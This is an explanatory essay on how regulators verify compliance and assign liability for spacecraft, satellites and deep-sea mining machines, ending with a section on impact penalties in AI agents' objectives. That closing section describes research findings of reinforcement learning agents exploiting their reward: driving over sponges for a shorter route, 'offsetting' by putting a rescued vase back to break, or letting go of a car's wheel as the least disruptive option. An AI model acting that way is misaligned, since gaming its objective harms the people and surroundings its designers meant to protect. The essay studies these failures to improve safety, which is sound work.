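A regulator that sets a limit needs evidence that operators keep to it. A factory inspector can arrive unannounced and take a sample from the waste pipe. Nobody can do that on Mars or in orbit, and at a depth of 4,000 metres an inspector would depend on the operator's own ship and cameras. Regulators therefore rely on inspections before the machine leaves, reports from the operator during the mission, and whatever outsiders can observe.

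An inspector can examine the hardware before departure but cannot check what happens to it later. The operator knows most about what the machine is doing but has the most to lose by reporting a fault. Outsiders have less reason to hide a failure, but they can observe only what is detectable from a distance.

### Verifying a clean spacecraft

The team building a Mars lander writes a plan for keeping it clean and takes swabs during assembly to estimate how many spores it carries. Technicians have to sample each part before other parts cover it. NASA has a planetary protection officer, who reviews the plan and can send people to take separate samples shortly before launch. The project then reports the final condition of the spacecraft. COSPAR receives reports on missions but has no inspectors.

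NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* reports that the 2024 policy moved towards a more "objectives-driven and case-assured" approach and set out what missions should document and report. When a team tailors its controls in this way, the reviewer has to judge an argument as well as a count. This takes more expertise and makes the reviewer's independence from the project more important.

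Swabs show the state of a surface only at the moment a technician samples it. They cannot reveal a later change in procedure or an item nobody knew was there.

### Curiosity's drill bits

Before NASA launched the rover Curiosity in November 2011, its builders sterilised a set of drill bits and sealed them in a box that was to stay closed until the rover reached Mars. Sterile bits would have allowed the rover to drill into ground that might contain ice or water. But engineers worried that a rough landing could damage the mechanism that loads bits into the drill. Before launch, they opened the box in clean conditions and fitted one bit so that the rover could drill even if the mechanism failed.

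Catharine Conley, then the planetary protection officer, learned of this only late in the preparations, and the project had not asked permission to depart from the procedure. Sterilising the bits again could have delayed the launch, and the next opportunity to fly to Mars was about 26 months away. NASA instead changed the mission's category from IVc, which allows work in special regions, to IVa, which does not.

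The new category was probably accurate, because scientists expected no ice or water within the rover's reach at its landing site in Gale Crater. But the protection now depended on the rover's route instead of its hardware. In 2016 researchers thought dark streaks on the mountain Curiosity was climbing might be seasonal flows of salty water, and NASA had to consider keeping the rover away from them.

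Counting spores could not have revealed the problem, because engineers can open a box in a clean room without pushing the lander over its limit. The safeguard was a sequence of steps, and the officer depended on the engineers to say whether they had followed it. A numbered seal would have shown that somebody had opened the box, but the officer needed to hear about the decision beforehand to have any say in it. The officer also worked in the NASA directorate that paid for the mission. NASA moved the post to its safety office in 2017.

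### Undeclared animals on a Moon lander

The Israeli lander Beresheet crashed in the Moon's Mare Serenitatis on 11 April 2019. It carried a small archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, a US group that wants to store human knowledge around the Solar System. That August, the public learned that the archive also contained thousands of tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years dried out. The foundation's founder said he had not told SpaceIL, the organisation behind the lander, about the tardigrades.

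The tardigrades cannot revive without water, so they are very unlikely to spread on the Moon. COSPAR puts the Moon in Category II, which sets no limit on spores, and reviewers might well have accepted the animals if somebody had declared them. The failure to declare them harmed the record, because scientists who later find biological material near the crash site will need to know what people brought there.

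Reviewers of a Category II mission mainly examine documents, so they have no reason to ask about an item the documents leave out. Stricter spore testing would not have helped, because the test detects bacteria on surfaces and many of the tardigrades were inside resin. COSPAR's current organic inventory for landings near the lunar poles might also have missed them, because it has a one-kilogram threshold and a few thousand dried tardigrades weigh less than a gram.

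A mission could protect itself against hidden alterations by asking a supplier for three identical sealed copies of an item, cutting open two at random and flying the third. This would always catch a supplier who had hidden something in all three, but one who altered only a single copy would have a one-in-three chance of getting that copy on board. Making three copies of a unique instrument is too expensive, so the mission would have to rely on a signed declaration and the supplier's fear of exposure.

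### Certification in place of review

US satellite regulation depends even more on declarations. The FCC's *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), an order of 22 July, replaces the agency's satellite rules with a system it calls "default to yes". DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) reports that most of the order takes effect 60 days after official publication, while some sections must wait for further government review.

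An applicant for a satellite licence describes the orbits, certifies whether the satellites will meet a list of debris criteria, and attaches a plan for limiting debris. Within 30 days, the FCC must publish the application for comment, dismiss it, or say what is missing. The public usually has 15 days to comment. If the application complies with the rules, staff presume that granting it is in the public interest. They concentrate on exceptions, such as a criterion that the applicant cannot meet, a request to waive a rule, or foreign ownership. An applicant who answers "no" to a criterion can still get a licence but has to justify the answer.

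The table lists the main debris criteria for satellites outside geostationary orbit and the evidence that an outsider could use to check each one.

| What the applicant certifies for each satellite | Evidence available to an outsider |
|---|---|
| It measures at least 10 cm in its smallest dimension, or 1 m if it operates above 2,000 km | Whether tracking stations can follow it |
| The chance that small debris will disable it and prevent disposal is at most 1 in 100 | A repeat of the calculation, given the design |
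| The chance that it will hit an object of 10 cm or more is at most 1 in 1,000 | A repeat of the calculation, given its size, orbit and reliability |
| The chance that surviving pieces will injure or kill someone is at most 1 in 10,000 | A repeat of the calculation, given the materials |
| Its design allows the operator to remove stored energy at the end of its life | Almost none once it is in orbit |
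| Its design and operation will bring it down within five years of the end of its mission | Tracking data, years later |
| Its disposal has at least a 90% chance of success | The fleet's record, once many satellites have retired |

Applicants have to use NASA's debris software or a more detailed tool, so they cannot pick a convenient method of calculation, but they still supply the inputs. They may also count the risk of hitting a large object as zero while the satellite can manoeuvre effectively. The result therefore depends heavily on the company's estimate of how often its satellites will fail, which nobody outside the company can verify before launch.

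The FCC can grant a licence without reviewing or approving the debris plan. It can also grant a conditional licence before the plan exists, if the applicant certifies that the finished system will comply. The applicant must then file the plan at least six months before any satellite is attached to its rocket, and may not launch until it has filed.

### The argument over trusting applicants

The FCC says that under the old rules its staff spent an extraordinary amount of time reading long descriptions that followed no standard format. Yes-or-no answers help staff find the unusual parts of an application quickly and let companies know in advance what to design for. Applicants sign under penalty of perjury and can lose their licences for false statements. A company with a history of violations or "anomalous events" does not get the presumption. The Secure World Foundation supported certification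 that takes account of risk in *Response to FCC NPRM on Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026).

The satellite company Viasat objected that certificates should not replace detailed evidence where the analysis is complex or other operators could be harmed. Verizon warned that more errors might go unchecked. The FCC answered that applicants still have to submit technical data, which the public can examine. This is a good answer for radio interference, because a rival whose signal would be degraded has the motive and expertise to check the figures. But debris risk is spread over every operator for decades, so no single company has much reason to use its 15 days to study a competitor's disposal plan.

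Two commenters, Howard and Stilwell, proposed periodic or random checks of certifications after licensing. The FCC rejected regular reviews as an unnecessary burden on licensees and staff. This is the weakest part of the order, because staff could check one plan in twenty in a small fraction of the time that the presumption saves, and applicants would not know which plans staff would pick. The FCC acknowledges in the order that correcting a violation after launch may be "technically impossible", so punishing a false certification may come too late to prevent the damage.

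The order also changes what operators promise. Amazon and the Canadian operator Telesat pointed out that no applicant can guarantee that every satellite will come down within five years, so applicants now certify that they will design and operate their satellites to meet that deadline. The matching rule for satellites already in orbit has a new exception for "catastrophic failure of satellite components". In 2024 the FCC refused to exempt failed satellites automatically. The new wording better reflects what a company can control, but a failed satellite is just as dangerous whether or not its owner has broken a rule, so the 90% disposal criterion now matters more.

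Some earlier promises have become direct duties. Operators must limit the probability of accidental explosions, keep their satellites trackable and, after a collision warning, take all possible steps to reduce the risk. The FCC can now act on a breach of these duties without showing that the original application was false.

NASA wanted a further criterion requiring large constellations to lower their satellites with thrusters and keep avoiding collisions until re-entry or a very low altitude, such as 250 kilometres. The FCC called this premature because neither agency had defined a large constellation. It is now asking whether all spacecraft, or only those in constellations above a certain size, should have to avoid collisions during their descent, and down to what altitude.

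### Position data that others can test

The order requires operators to send the predicted paths of all their spacecraft to the US military's 18th Space Defense Squadron and to at least one approved US tracking service. The files must include planned manoeuvres and the likely size of errors in the predicted paths. Operators must also name someone who is available day and night and has the authority to decide on an avoidance manoeuvre.

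The FCC encourages but does not require updates every eight hours for satellites in or passing through low orbit, and every 24 hours for those above it. The company Manifest Space had proposed updates every second below 4,000 kilometres, which the agency thought some operators would find difficult. Eight hours is longer than the five hours' warning Starlink had in its close encounter of late 2025, so the data would have helped only if the other operator had included its manoeuvre in an earlier file. The FCC is now considering more frequent updates.

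Predicted paths are good evidence because other people can test them. If an operator reports a standard error of 30 metres in one direction, about 95% of the satellite's actual positions should be within 60 metres of the prediction in that direction. If a tracking service with precise instruments finds half of them outside that range, the operator is understating its errors. Regular comparisons would address SpaceX's complaint about other operators' data, at least for companies that need a US licence or access to the US market.

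Operators of satellites outside geostationary orbit must also file a safety report every six months, much as SpaceX already does for Starlink. They must report how many close approaches they identified, how many of these led to action, how many satellites they took out of service and how many re-entered. The rule does not require them to separate planned retirements from failures, so readers cannot calculate the disposal success rate from these totals. The FCC is asking whether the reports should also cover disposal failures and satellites that cannot manoeuvre as intended.

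### What radar can confirm

Ground radars routinely track objects larger than about 10 centimetres in low orbit without the owner's cooperation. An operator cannot convincingly claim that a satellite has come down while other people's radars still detect it. This is why ESA can publish compliance rates without asking companies for their figures.

Tracking cannot confirm passivation. NASA recommended that the half-yearly reports cover it, along with high-risk events, releases of debris and the quality of position data. The FCC declined to add these items for now and asked for comments. The final pressure and voltage readings before shutdown would be easy to collect as evidence of passivation. They would still come from the operator, but engineers could look for implausible values or compare them with readings from similar satellites.

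### A seabed that only the contractor sees

The deep seabed has no equivalent of a radar network. Satellites can follow a mining ship, but seawater hides the collector, its sediment plume and the animals. An independent team would need its own ship and underwater vehicles, and would have to keep going back for years. The contractor therefore supplies nearly all the data, from the baseline survey to the monitoring after mining.

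According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission told the Council in July 2026 that most contractors were carrying out their exploration plans satisfactorily and that some had done excellent science. But it said many needed to explain better how their studies would contribute to baseline data and later impact assessments. This matters because a contractor may photograph thousands of animals and still be unable to say what mining changed, if it never returned to the same sites or counted in the same way.

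DOSI warned the Council that contractors also differ in how much they sample, which could leave considerable gaps in the baseline. Suppose a species turns up in one sample in twenty. A contractor who takes 50 samples has a 92% chance of finding it, while one who takes 10 has a 40% chance. The second contractor's area will seem to contain fewer species even if both areas are identical. If the second contractor misses a species and mining later wipes it out there, the baseline will contain no record that it lived in the area.

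The ISA stores contractors' data in a database called DeepData, where environmental data are public but data on the mineral deposits are confidential. In July, the Council asked the ISA's secretariat to prioritize maintaining and developing the database. Outsiders can use the public data to compare neighbouring areas and look for implausible results, such as a turbidity sensor whose readings never vary, but they cannot recover measurements that a contractor never made.

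### Inspectors, direct data and whistle-blowers

The draft mining rules would give the ISA its own inspectors, but delegates have not settled their powers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists several open questions, including whether inspectors must avoid interfering with production when they examine equipment, and whether they may enter offices on land, where a state has jurisdiction. A ban on any interference would rule out some useful tests, such as having the contractor stop the collector to see whether the turbidity readings fall.

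Some delegations also asked how an inspector's order to suspend an activity would differ from a suspension by the Council. One suggested that an inspector who gives an urgent order orally should confirm it in writing within 24 hours.

Even an inspector on the ship would see the seabed only through the contractor's instruments. Remote electronic monitoring could provide a continuous record, for example by automatically logging the collector's position and sensor readings. The ISA's African members want standards for such monitoring, and for inspections and reports, in place before anyone applies to mine.

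Germany proposed that independent experts, in addition to the contractor, monitor the effects of mining, at least in the early phase. It also wanted monitoring data to reach the ISA immediately where feasible and, wherever possible, without going through the contractor. Supporters argued that the contractor should not be the only source of data. Opponents questioned the added value, and others feared duplication or pointed to the technical difficulty of sending data in real time.

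The technical objection is strong for video from instruments without a cable but weak for simple measurements. Fifty turbidity sensors each sending 20 bytes a minute would need about 130 bits per second, or about 4% of the 3,200 that the acoustic modem described earlier can carry. A collector on a cable could send far more. Either way, the ship could forward the readings by satellite.

Direct transmission would make the readings harder to edit, but a contractor could still place a sensor where the current carries the plume away from it. The ISA would therefore have to choose the sensor positions itself, preferably after seeing the mining plan. Sealed instruments could add a digital signature to each reading to make later changes detectable. For mud and animals, the contractor could send half of each sample to an independent laboratory, which would recount a random selection of these.

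People inside the organisations knew about the opened box on Curiosity and the animals on Beresheet, but none of these measures would have exposed either. The ISA is discussing a whistle-blowing policy that would give such people a safe way to report violations. Delegates agreed in July that the policy should apply to the whole organisation rather than appear only in the mining rules, and Germany wanted it to cover exploration as well. Mexico asked for secure reporting channels, protection against retaliation, and safeguards for contractors against malicious allegations. Several members wanted to consult the UN Ethics Office about a cooperative arrangement, which could help keep complaints away from people who work closely with contractors. The Council has not yet adopted a policy.

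### Checking again after a design change

Evidence about one machine may not apply to its successor. Under the new US rules, most satellite licences last 20 years by default, so a company whose satellites work for five years could launch four generations under one licence. Replacements outside geostationary orbit no longer have to be "technically identical" to the originals. The company needs new approval only for a major modification, such as one that raises the debris risk above the licensed level. In practice the company first decides for itself whether a change is major, although it must tell the FCC about any significant change to its debris plan within 30 days.

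A new battery or a new version of the collision avoidance software may seem minor to the company but still make failures more common, and it takes many satellites to find out. Even with no failures, an operator needs 29 successful disposals to be 95% confident that the true success rate is at least 90%, and 299 for a rate of at least 99%. The calculation assumes that the satellites are alike, so after a major redesign the old record is only a partial guide.

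Most disposals also happen years after launch, and by then the company may have put thousands of satellites of the new design into orbit. A regulator could limit how many may go to high altitudes until the company has brought some down early and shown that the disposal system works.

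## Who answers for the damage, and how operators avoid the rules

Evidence that an operator broke a limit is of little use unless somebody has to stop or pay. In space, international law makes governments responsible, and they can try to recover the money from the company. On the seabed, responsibility falls first on the mining contractor, and its sponsoring state pays only for its own failures. Both systems leave some damage that nobody has to pay for, and a company that dislikes one regulator can sometimes apply to another.

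### Governments answer for their companies' satellites

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which need a state's "authorization and continuing supervision". This goes further than general international law, under which a state usually answers only for its own failure to control a company. Many lawyers read Article VI to mean that a private operator's breach of the treaty is the state's own breach.

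The Liability Convention of 1972 makes the "launching state" liable for accidents. This means any state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. A satellite can have several launching states, and a victim can claim the full sum from any of them. The launching states remain liable even if the owner later sells the satellite abroad.

The convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. Bacteria that contaminate a habitat on Mars don't damage anyone's property, and a cloud of debris doesn't either until a fragment hits something. The convention therefore covers little of the harm that planetary protection and debris rules are meant to prevent.

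### Cosmos 954 and the collision of 2009

A launching state is liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if it did nothing wrong. Cosmos 954 was a Soviet radar satellite with a small nuclear reactor, which was supposed to climb to a high orbit at the end of the mission. This failed, and on 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over northern Canada, scattering radioactive debris along a strip about 600 kilometres long. Canada did not have to prove Soviet fault, but it did have to argue that contaminated land counted as damaged property. It put the cost of the search and clean-up at nearly C$14 million, claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 accepted C$3 million, which the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability.

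In orbit, a launching state has to pay for damage to another state's satellite only if it or "persons for whom it is responsible" were at fault. After Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, a lawyer could have made a case against either side. Russia had left the dead Cosmos 2251 in a busy orbit, but no binding rule required it to remove a satellite launched in 1993. The American company Iridium could manoeuvre its satellite, but a public forecast had put the miss distance at 584 metres, and no rule required the company to act on such imprecise warnings. A Russian rocket had also launched Iridium 33, so Russia was arguably a launching state of both satellites. Neither government made a claim.

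The convention does not define fault, and no tribunal has yet had to do so. A claimant could use the voluntary IADC guidelines as evidence of what a careful operator does. But the claimant must first know whose object caused the damage, and the victim of an untracked fragment usually has nobody to sue.

### Fault when software chose the manoeuvre

Suppose a satellite's software calculates a collision probability of 5 in a million and doesn't change course, and the satellite hits one belonging to another country. On the narrowest reading of the convention, the software cannot be at fault because it is not a "person". If its designers and operators took reasonable care, the victim receives nothing. This reading stays close to the text, but it would reward a company for handing its riskiest decisions to a machine.

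Scholars who want to keep the existing rule but avoid that result look for human fault earlier, in the design, the testing, the choice of threshold, or the decision to let the software act alone. This approach would fit the Aeolus encounter of 2019, when SpaceX's alert system had a bug. If the two satellites had collided, a tribunal could have asked how the company tested its alerts and whether it had a backup. Such fault is hard to prove because the operator holds the logs. If the satellite uses machine learning, even complete logs may not show why it acted as it did.

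Another approach is to judge the manoeuvre by whether a competent operator with the same data would have made it. The victim then does not have to trace the error to a particular engineer. But operators disagree about what competence requires. In the satellite example, staying on course was right under the usual threshold but wrong under SpaceX's stricter one.

Some lawyers would instead extend liability without fault to orbit, at least for autonomous satellites. This would be simplest for a victim whose own satellite was dead or following an announced path. But if both satellites were manoeuvring autonomously, each state would have to pay for the other's loss, whichever manoeuvre was worse. States would also have to amend the convention or agree on a new one. A smaller change would be to presume that the operator was at fault but let it rebut this with its logs and test records, which would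 put the burden of proof on the party with the evidence.

Software also changes how governments can supervise operators. Starlink satellites make more than 1,100 avoidance manoeuvres a day, and no agency could review each one. A government can still approve the threshold for manoeuvres, test new versions of the software, require reports of failures, and keep the power to suspend automatic manoeuvres. The FCC's half-yearly reports do part of this. But the FCC also relies on self-certification without regular checks afterwards, which is harder to reconcile with a duty of "continuing" supervision.

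### What a sponsoring state owes on the seabed

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor NORI's exploration contract but feared it could not pay for a serious accident. It asked the ISA in 2010 to seek legal advice. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that hears seabed cases, gave its advisory opinion in February 2011.

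The Chamber held that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to make its contractor comply. The state must make the best possible efforts but does not have to guarantee the result. It has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, because a contract with the company is not enough. The required care increases with the risk and can change as knowledge improves. A state that ignores plausible signs of danger because the science is incomplete has not been diligent. Sponsoring states also have direct duties, such as making sure that the contractor assesses environmental impacts and that victims can seek compensation in the state's courts.

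Nauru had hoped for easier terms for developing countries, but the Chamber applied the same general standard to rich and poor states because companies might otherwise register with "sponsoring States of convenience".

A sponsor is liable only if it neglected its duties and this caused the damage. Suppose a contractor violates its permit and buries part of a protected area in sediment. The contractor owes compensation for the actual damage, but if it is bankrupt and its sponsor was diligent, nobody pays. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the ISA set up a trust fund. Damage can also go uncompensated when a contractor follows every rule, because the convention makes contractors liable only for wrongful acts. Until the ISA sets binding environmental thresholds, much of the harm from mining could go uncompensated for this second reason.

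The opinion is broader than the Liability Convention in one way. The Chamber accepted that compensation could cover harm to the marine environment and to the Area itself, and that the ISA might be entitled to claim it.

### Fines, bonds, insurance and funds

In October 2023 the FCC announced its first penalty for space debris. The US broadcaster DISH had promised to raise its satellite EchoStar-7 about 300 kilometres above the geostationary orbit at the end of its life. In 2022 the company found that the satellite had too little propellant and left it only about 122 kilometres above that orbit, inside the protected band. DISH admitted liability and paid $150,000. It pointed out that the satellite dated from 2002 and was exempt from the FCC's minimum disposal altitude, and that the agency had not found any specific danger.

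Climbing the missing 178 kilometres would have required a speed change of about 6.5 metres per second. A geostationary satellite uses around 50 metres per second a year to hold its position, so the same propellant could keep it working for about seven weeks. If the satellite earned $20 million a year, those weeks would bring in about $2.6 million, or 17 times the penalty. DISH did not necessarily plan the shortfall, but an operator in the same position would have a financial reason to leave too little fuel for disposal.

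A small US company, Swarm Technologies, had paid more for ignoring the regulator. The FCC refused to authorise its four satellites because they might be too small to track, but Swarm launched them from India in January 2018 anyway and later settled for $900,000. Both penalties are far smaller than the cost of removing an object from orbit. In 2020 ESA agreed to pay €86 million for a first removal mission, although that price included developing the technology.

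Regulators could take the money in advance through a disposal bond, which an operator would deposit for each satellite and get back after disposing of it successfully. With a bond of $1 million, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% would save the operator an average of $90,000 per satellite, so spending up to that amount on reliability would be worthwhile. The FCC considered such bonds in 2020, and companies objected to tying up capital for years. A yearly fee would avoid that problem. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine calculated in 2020 that the best fee would rise to about $235,000 per satellite per year by 2040, which is more than DISH's entire penalty.

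Insurance works better for sudden accidents than for slow environmental harm, because an insurer needs an identifiable event and a loss it can price. US law requires launch companies to cover third-party claims up to $500 million, but this cover applies to launch and re-entry, not to the years a satellite spends in orbit.

The ISA may fine contractors in proportion to the seriousness of a violation. Its draft mining rules would add a financial guarantee from each contractor and a compensation fund that could fill the gaps the Chamber described. Murray (2026) reports in *Deep sea mining in 2026* that the Council did not resolve liability or environmental compensation at its March meeting. Members have also not settled whether parent companies must commit to backing their subsidiaries. Without that commitment, a claimant may be able to recover only from the assets of the subsidiary that signed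 the contract.

A parent company may not have enough money either. The Metals Company lost about $320 million in 2025 and ended the year with about $162 million available, according to Murray. If a tribunal valued the damage from mining at $2 million per square kilometre, paying for 81 square kilometres would use up all the available money. The mining machine described earlier would clear that area in less than a year.

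### The Metals Company's two routes

The Canadian firm The Metals Company has two subsidiaries with ISA exploration contracts in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. One, NORI, signed its contract in July 2011, five months after the advisory opinion. Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). In 2021 Nauru triggered a treaty clause that gave the ISA two years to finish its mining rules, but the ISA missed the July 2023 deadline.

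In March 2025 another subsidiary, TMC USA, announced that it would apply to mine under US law instead. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. Congress intended the act to apply only until a treaty replaced it, but the United States never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention. Earthjustice's *Breaking Down Deep-Sea Mining Regulatory Authority* notes that nobody has yet used the act to authorise mining. President Trump ordered faster permits in April 2025, and in January 2026 NOAA changed its regulations to let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

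TMC USA's combined application covers about 65,000 square kilometres, with an estimated 619 million tonnes of wet nodules, and overlaps the areas that NORI and TOML hold under ISA contracts. Greenpeace told the ISA Council that the US applications drew on data NORI had gathered under its ISA contract. If so, a contractor can use access granted by one regulator to prepare an application to a rival regulator.

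The ISA responded with an inquiry. In July 2025 the Council asked contractors at risk of breaking their obligations for more information, and NORI replied that this decision was unlawful. In March 2026 the ISA told NORI that it needed "specific attention" for possible non-compliance and gave it until 31 May to answer. NORI asked what the questions meant and what their legal basis was. The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission replied that the commission was not in session.

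NORI and TOML took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber on 5 June. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings the Chamber has heard. NORI wanted the Chamber to suspend the ISA's inquiry and stop it from affecting the renewal of NORI's contract. On 18 July, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges unanimously ordered the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions, but let the inquiry continue. They cannot review how the ISA uses its discretion, only whether it treats the contractor fairly.

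Both sides accepted the order but described it differently. TMC presents it as protection for its subsidiaries' rights (Ocean News, *Tribunal Rules ISA Must Honor TMC Contractor Rights in Seabed Dispute*). The ISA stressed that it does not prejudge the merits (Ocean Mining Intel, *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*, 2026). Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026) concludes that the order preserves the ISA's supervisory role while adding procedural safeguards, which is closest to what the judges ordered.

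Two days after the order, the Council approved NORI's request for an extension. France, Germany and several other members insisted that the approval did not prejudge the inquiry. The Council also gave the commission until the end of the second part of its 2027 session to clarify its questions to the contractors, so NORI may not have to answer them for another year.

The US process has moved faster. On 30 September 2026 two conservation groups sued NOAA over a separate TMC USA application, which covers only exploration. They object that NOAA certified the application, a step towards a licence, without publishing studies of the environmental effects or evidence that the company qualified. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account. A ruling in their favour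 would not directly decide the combined application.

Public comments on the combined application closed on 19 October. Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA Consolidated Application for Nodule Recovery* lists the remaining steps as certification, a draft impact statement for public comment, and a final decision. The company had forecast a decision by the end of March 2027, but on 9 November it said it expected one by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). If NOAA takes the steps in order, that date would give it about eight weeks from the close of comments to complete them all. By 5 December 2026 it had not announced a decision.

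### Whose permission counts

The US holds that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and that a treaty cannot take this freedom away from a country that never joined. The 1980 act claims no sovereignty over the seabed and requires reasonable regard for other states' interests. At the ISA's July meeting, the US delegation said its country's rules were based on strong environmental and transparency standards, and that the US had so far only announced that it had received applications. TMC's chief executive, Gerard Barron, likewise calls NOAA's process "transparent, rules-based" in Ocean Mining Intel's *NOAA Certifies TMC USA’s USA B Exploration License Application* (2026).

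ISA members answer that the seabed is the common heritage of humankind, and that nobody can acquire its minerals except through the ISA. France and Spain told the Council that unilateral mining falls outside international law. Applications made outside the ISA also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the ISA has reserved for its own planned mining arm, partly for the benefit of developing countries. Coalter Lathrop, an international lawyer, told Duke Law (2026) that bypassing the ISA could undermine the legal order that supports rights the United States relies on, such as navigating and laying submarine cables.

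The disagreement is about whether the common heritage rule has become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The ISA's nearly universal membership supports its members' view that the rule is customary law, as does the US vote for a UN declaration of the principle in 1970. But a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can be exempt from it, and the United States rejected the convention's seabed regime in 1982. The US claim to the minerals is therefore weak but arguable.

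The United States has much less room to argue about pollution. Mathlouthi separates the convention's rules on who may take the nodules from its duties to prevent pollution, and argues that customary law binds the United States too to duties of prevention, due diligence and prior impact assessment. The Chamber's 2011 opinion supports part of this, since it treated impact assessment as a duty under customary law. On this view, responsibility for a plume that drifts into a neighbouring area still exists outside the ISA system, and is concentrated on the state that issued the licence.

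No court can easily enforce this against the United States without its consent. The ISA Council could ask the Chamber for another advisory opinion, as members discussed in July, but it would not bind the United States. Commercial pressure may have more effect. Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, questions whether insurers and companies outside the United States would take part in mining under a US licence. Allseas, which owns the ship that carried out NORI's collector test, is based in Switzerland, an ISA member.

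The ISA can also suspend or terminate a contract for serious, persistent and wilful violations, but it must first let the contractor exhaust its legal remedies. By then The Metals Company could be mining the same ground with a US permit, in which case losing the ISA contract would hurt it much less.

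## Impact penalties: writing low impact into an AI agent's objective

Fines and liability rules give companies a reason to build machines that do less damage. AI researchers have also tried to limit damage through the machine's own objective, by subtracting a penalty for side effects from the score that an agent learns to maximise. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. Researchers have tested such penalties mainly in small simulated worlds and, more recently, on language models.

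### Why a task reward leaves side effects unpriced

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward, a number its designers calculate from the results. Suppose the designers of a seabed collector award one point per kilogram of nodules. If the route through a field of sponges is a minute shorter than the route around it, the agent will learn to drive over the sponges, because it can spend the extra minute collecting nodules and loses no points for crushing sponges. The designers could deduct points for crushed sponges, but they would need another deduction for every other kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

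An impact penalty is meant to cover side effects in general, without such a list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give its general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The function d, called an impact measure, calculates how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and the weight β determines how many points the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

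Krakovna and colleagues compare two tasks. A robot crossing a room will break a vase if it takes the shortest path, but it can go around the vase and lose only a few seconds. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but make the omelette impossible. An impact penalty can protect the vase and still allow the omelette if its weight is set so that the penalty exceeds the value of the few seconds but not the value of the omelette. However, the penalty does not set a fixed limit on damage, because whatever its weight, a large enough task reward will make some damage worthwhile.

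### Three baselines and what each gets wrong

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner. The agent only has to reach a goal square and can do so without touching the belt. But once the diner eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent is penalized unless it takes the dish off the belt first. Under the same penalty, an agent on the seabed would have a reason to stop animals from feeding or currents from moving sand.

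The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a world in which nobody ever switches the agent on. Krakovna and colleagues instead simulate an agent that does nothing at every step. In both versions, the agent is no longer penalized for the eaten sushi, because the diner would have eaten it anyway.

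However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another simulated world, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Suppose the agent loses one point for each step of deviation in an episode of 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and leaves it alone loses 18 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it keeps the 50 points and the penalty ends as soon as the vase breaks.

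The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives a penalty once, when it lifts the vase, and after that the baseline includes an intact vase.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase rescued from the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Vase stays safe |
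| Inaction from the start | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent may put the vase back to break |
| Inaction in the last step | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Vase stays safe |

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted in that step, so the agent gets no penalty. To catch the damage, the designers have to simulate two futures after every action, one with the action and one without, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent put it on the belt. These simulations require a good model of the environment, which operators of machines in unexplored places lack.

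Inaction is also a poor baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it stops steering. The baseline then includes the crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, as Krakovna and colleagues note. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) warns that such an agent might treat letting go of the wheel as the least disruptive option. The same problem applies to a satellite that has to keep avoiding collisions. Designers would therefore have to define a safe default for every kind of machine instead of using inaction.

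### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The designers also have to choose the impact measure. One option is to check whether the agent could still return the world to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does something it can't undo, so once it has broken one vase, breaking another 99 adds no penalty.

Relative reachability, the measure proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, instead counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

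d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is the reachability of state s from state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version, it decreases with each step needed to get there. Because of the "max", the agent is penalized only for reducing reachability, not for making new states reachable.

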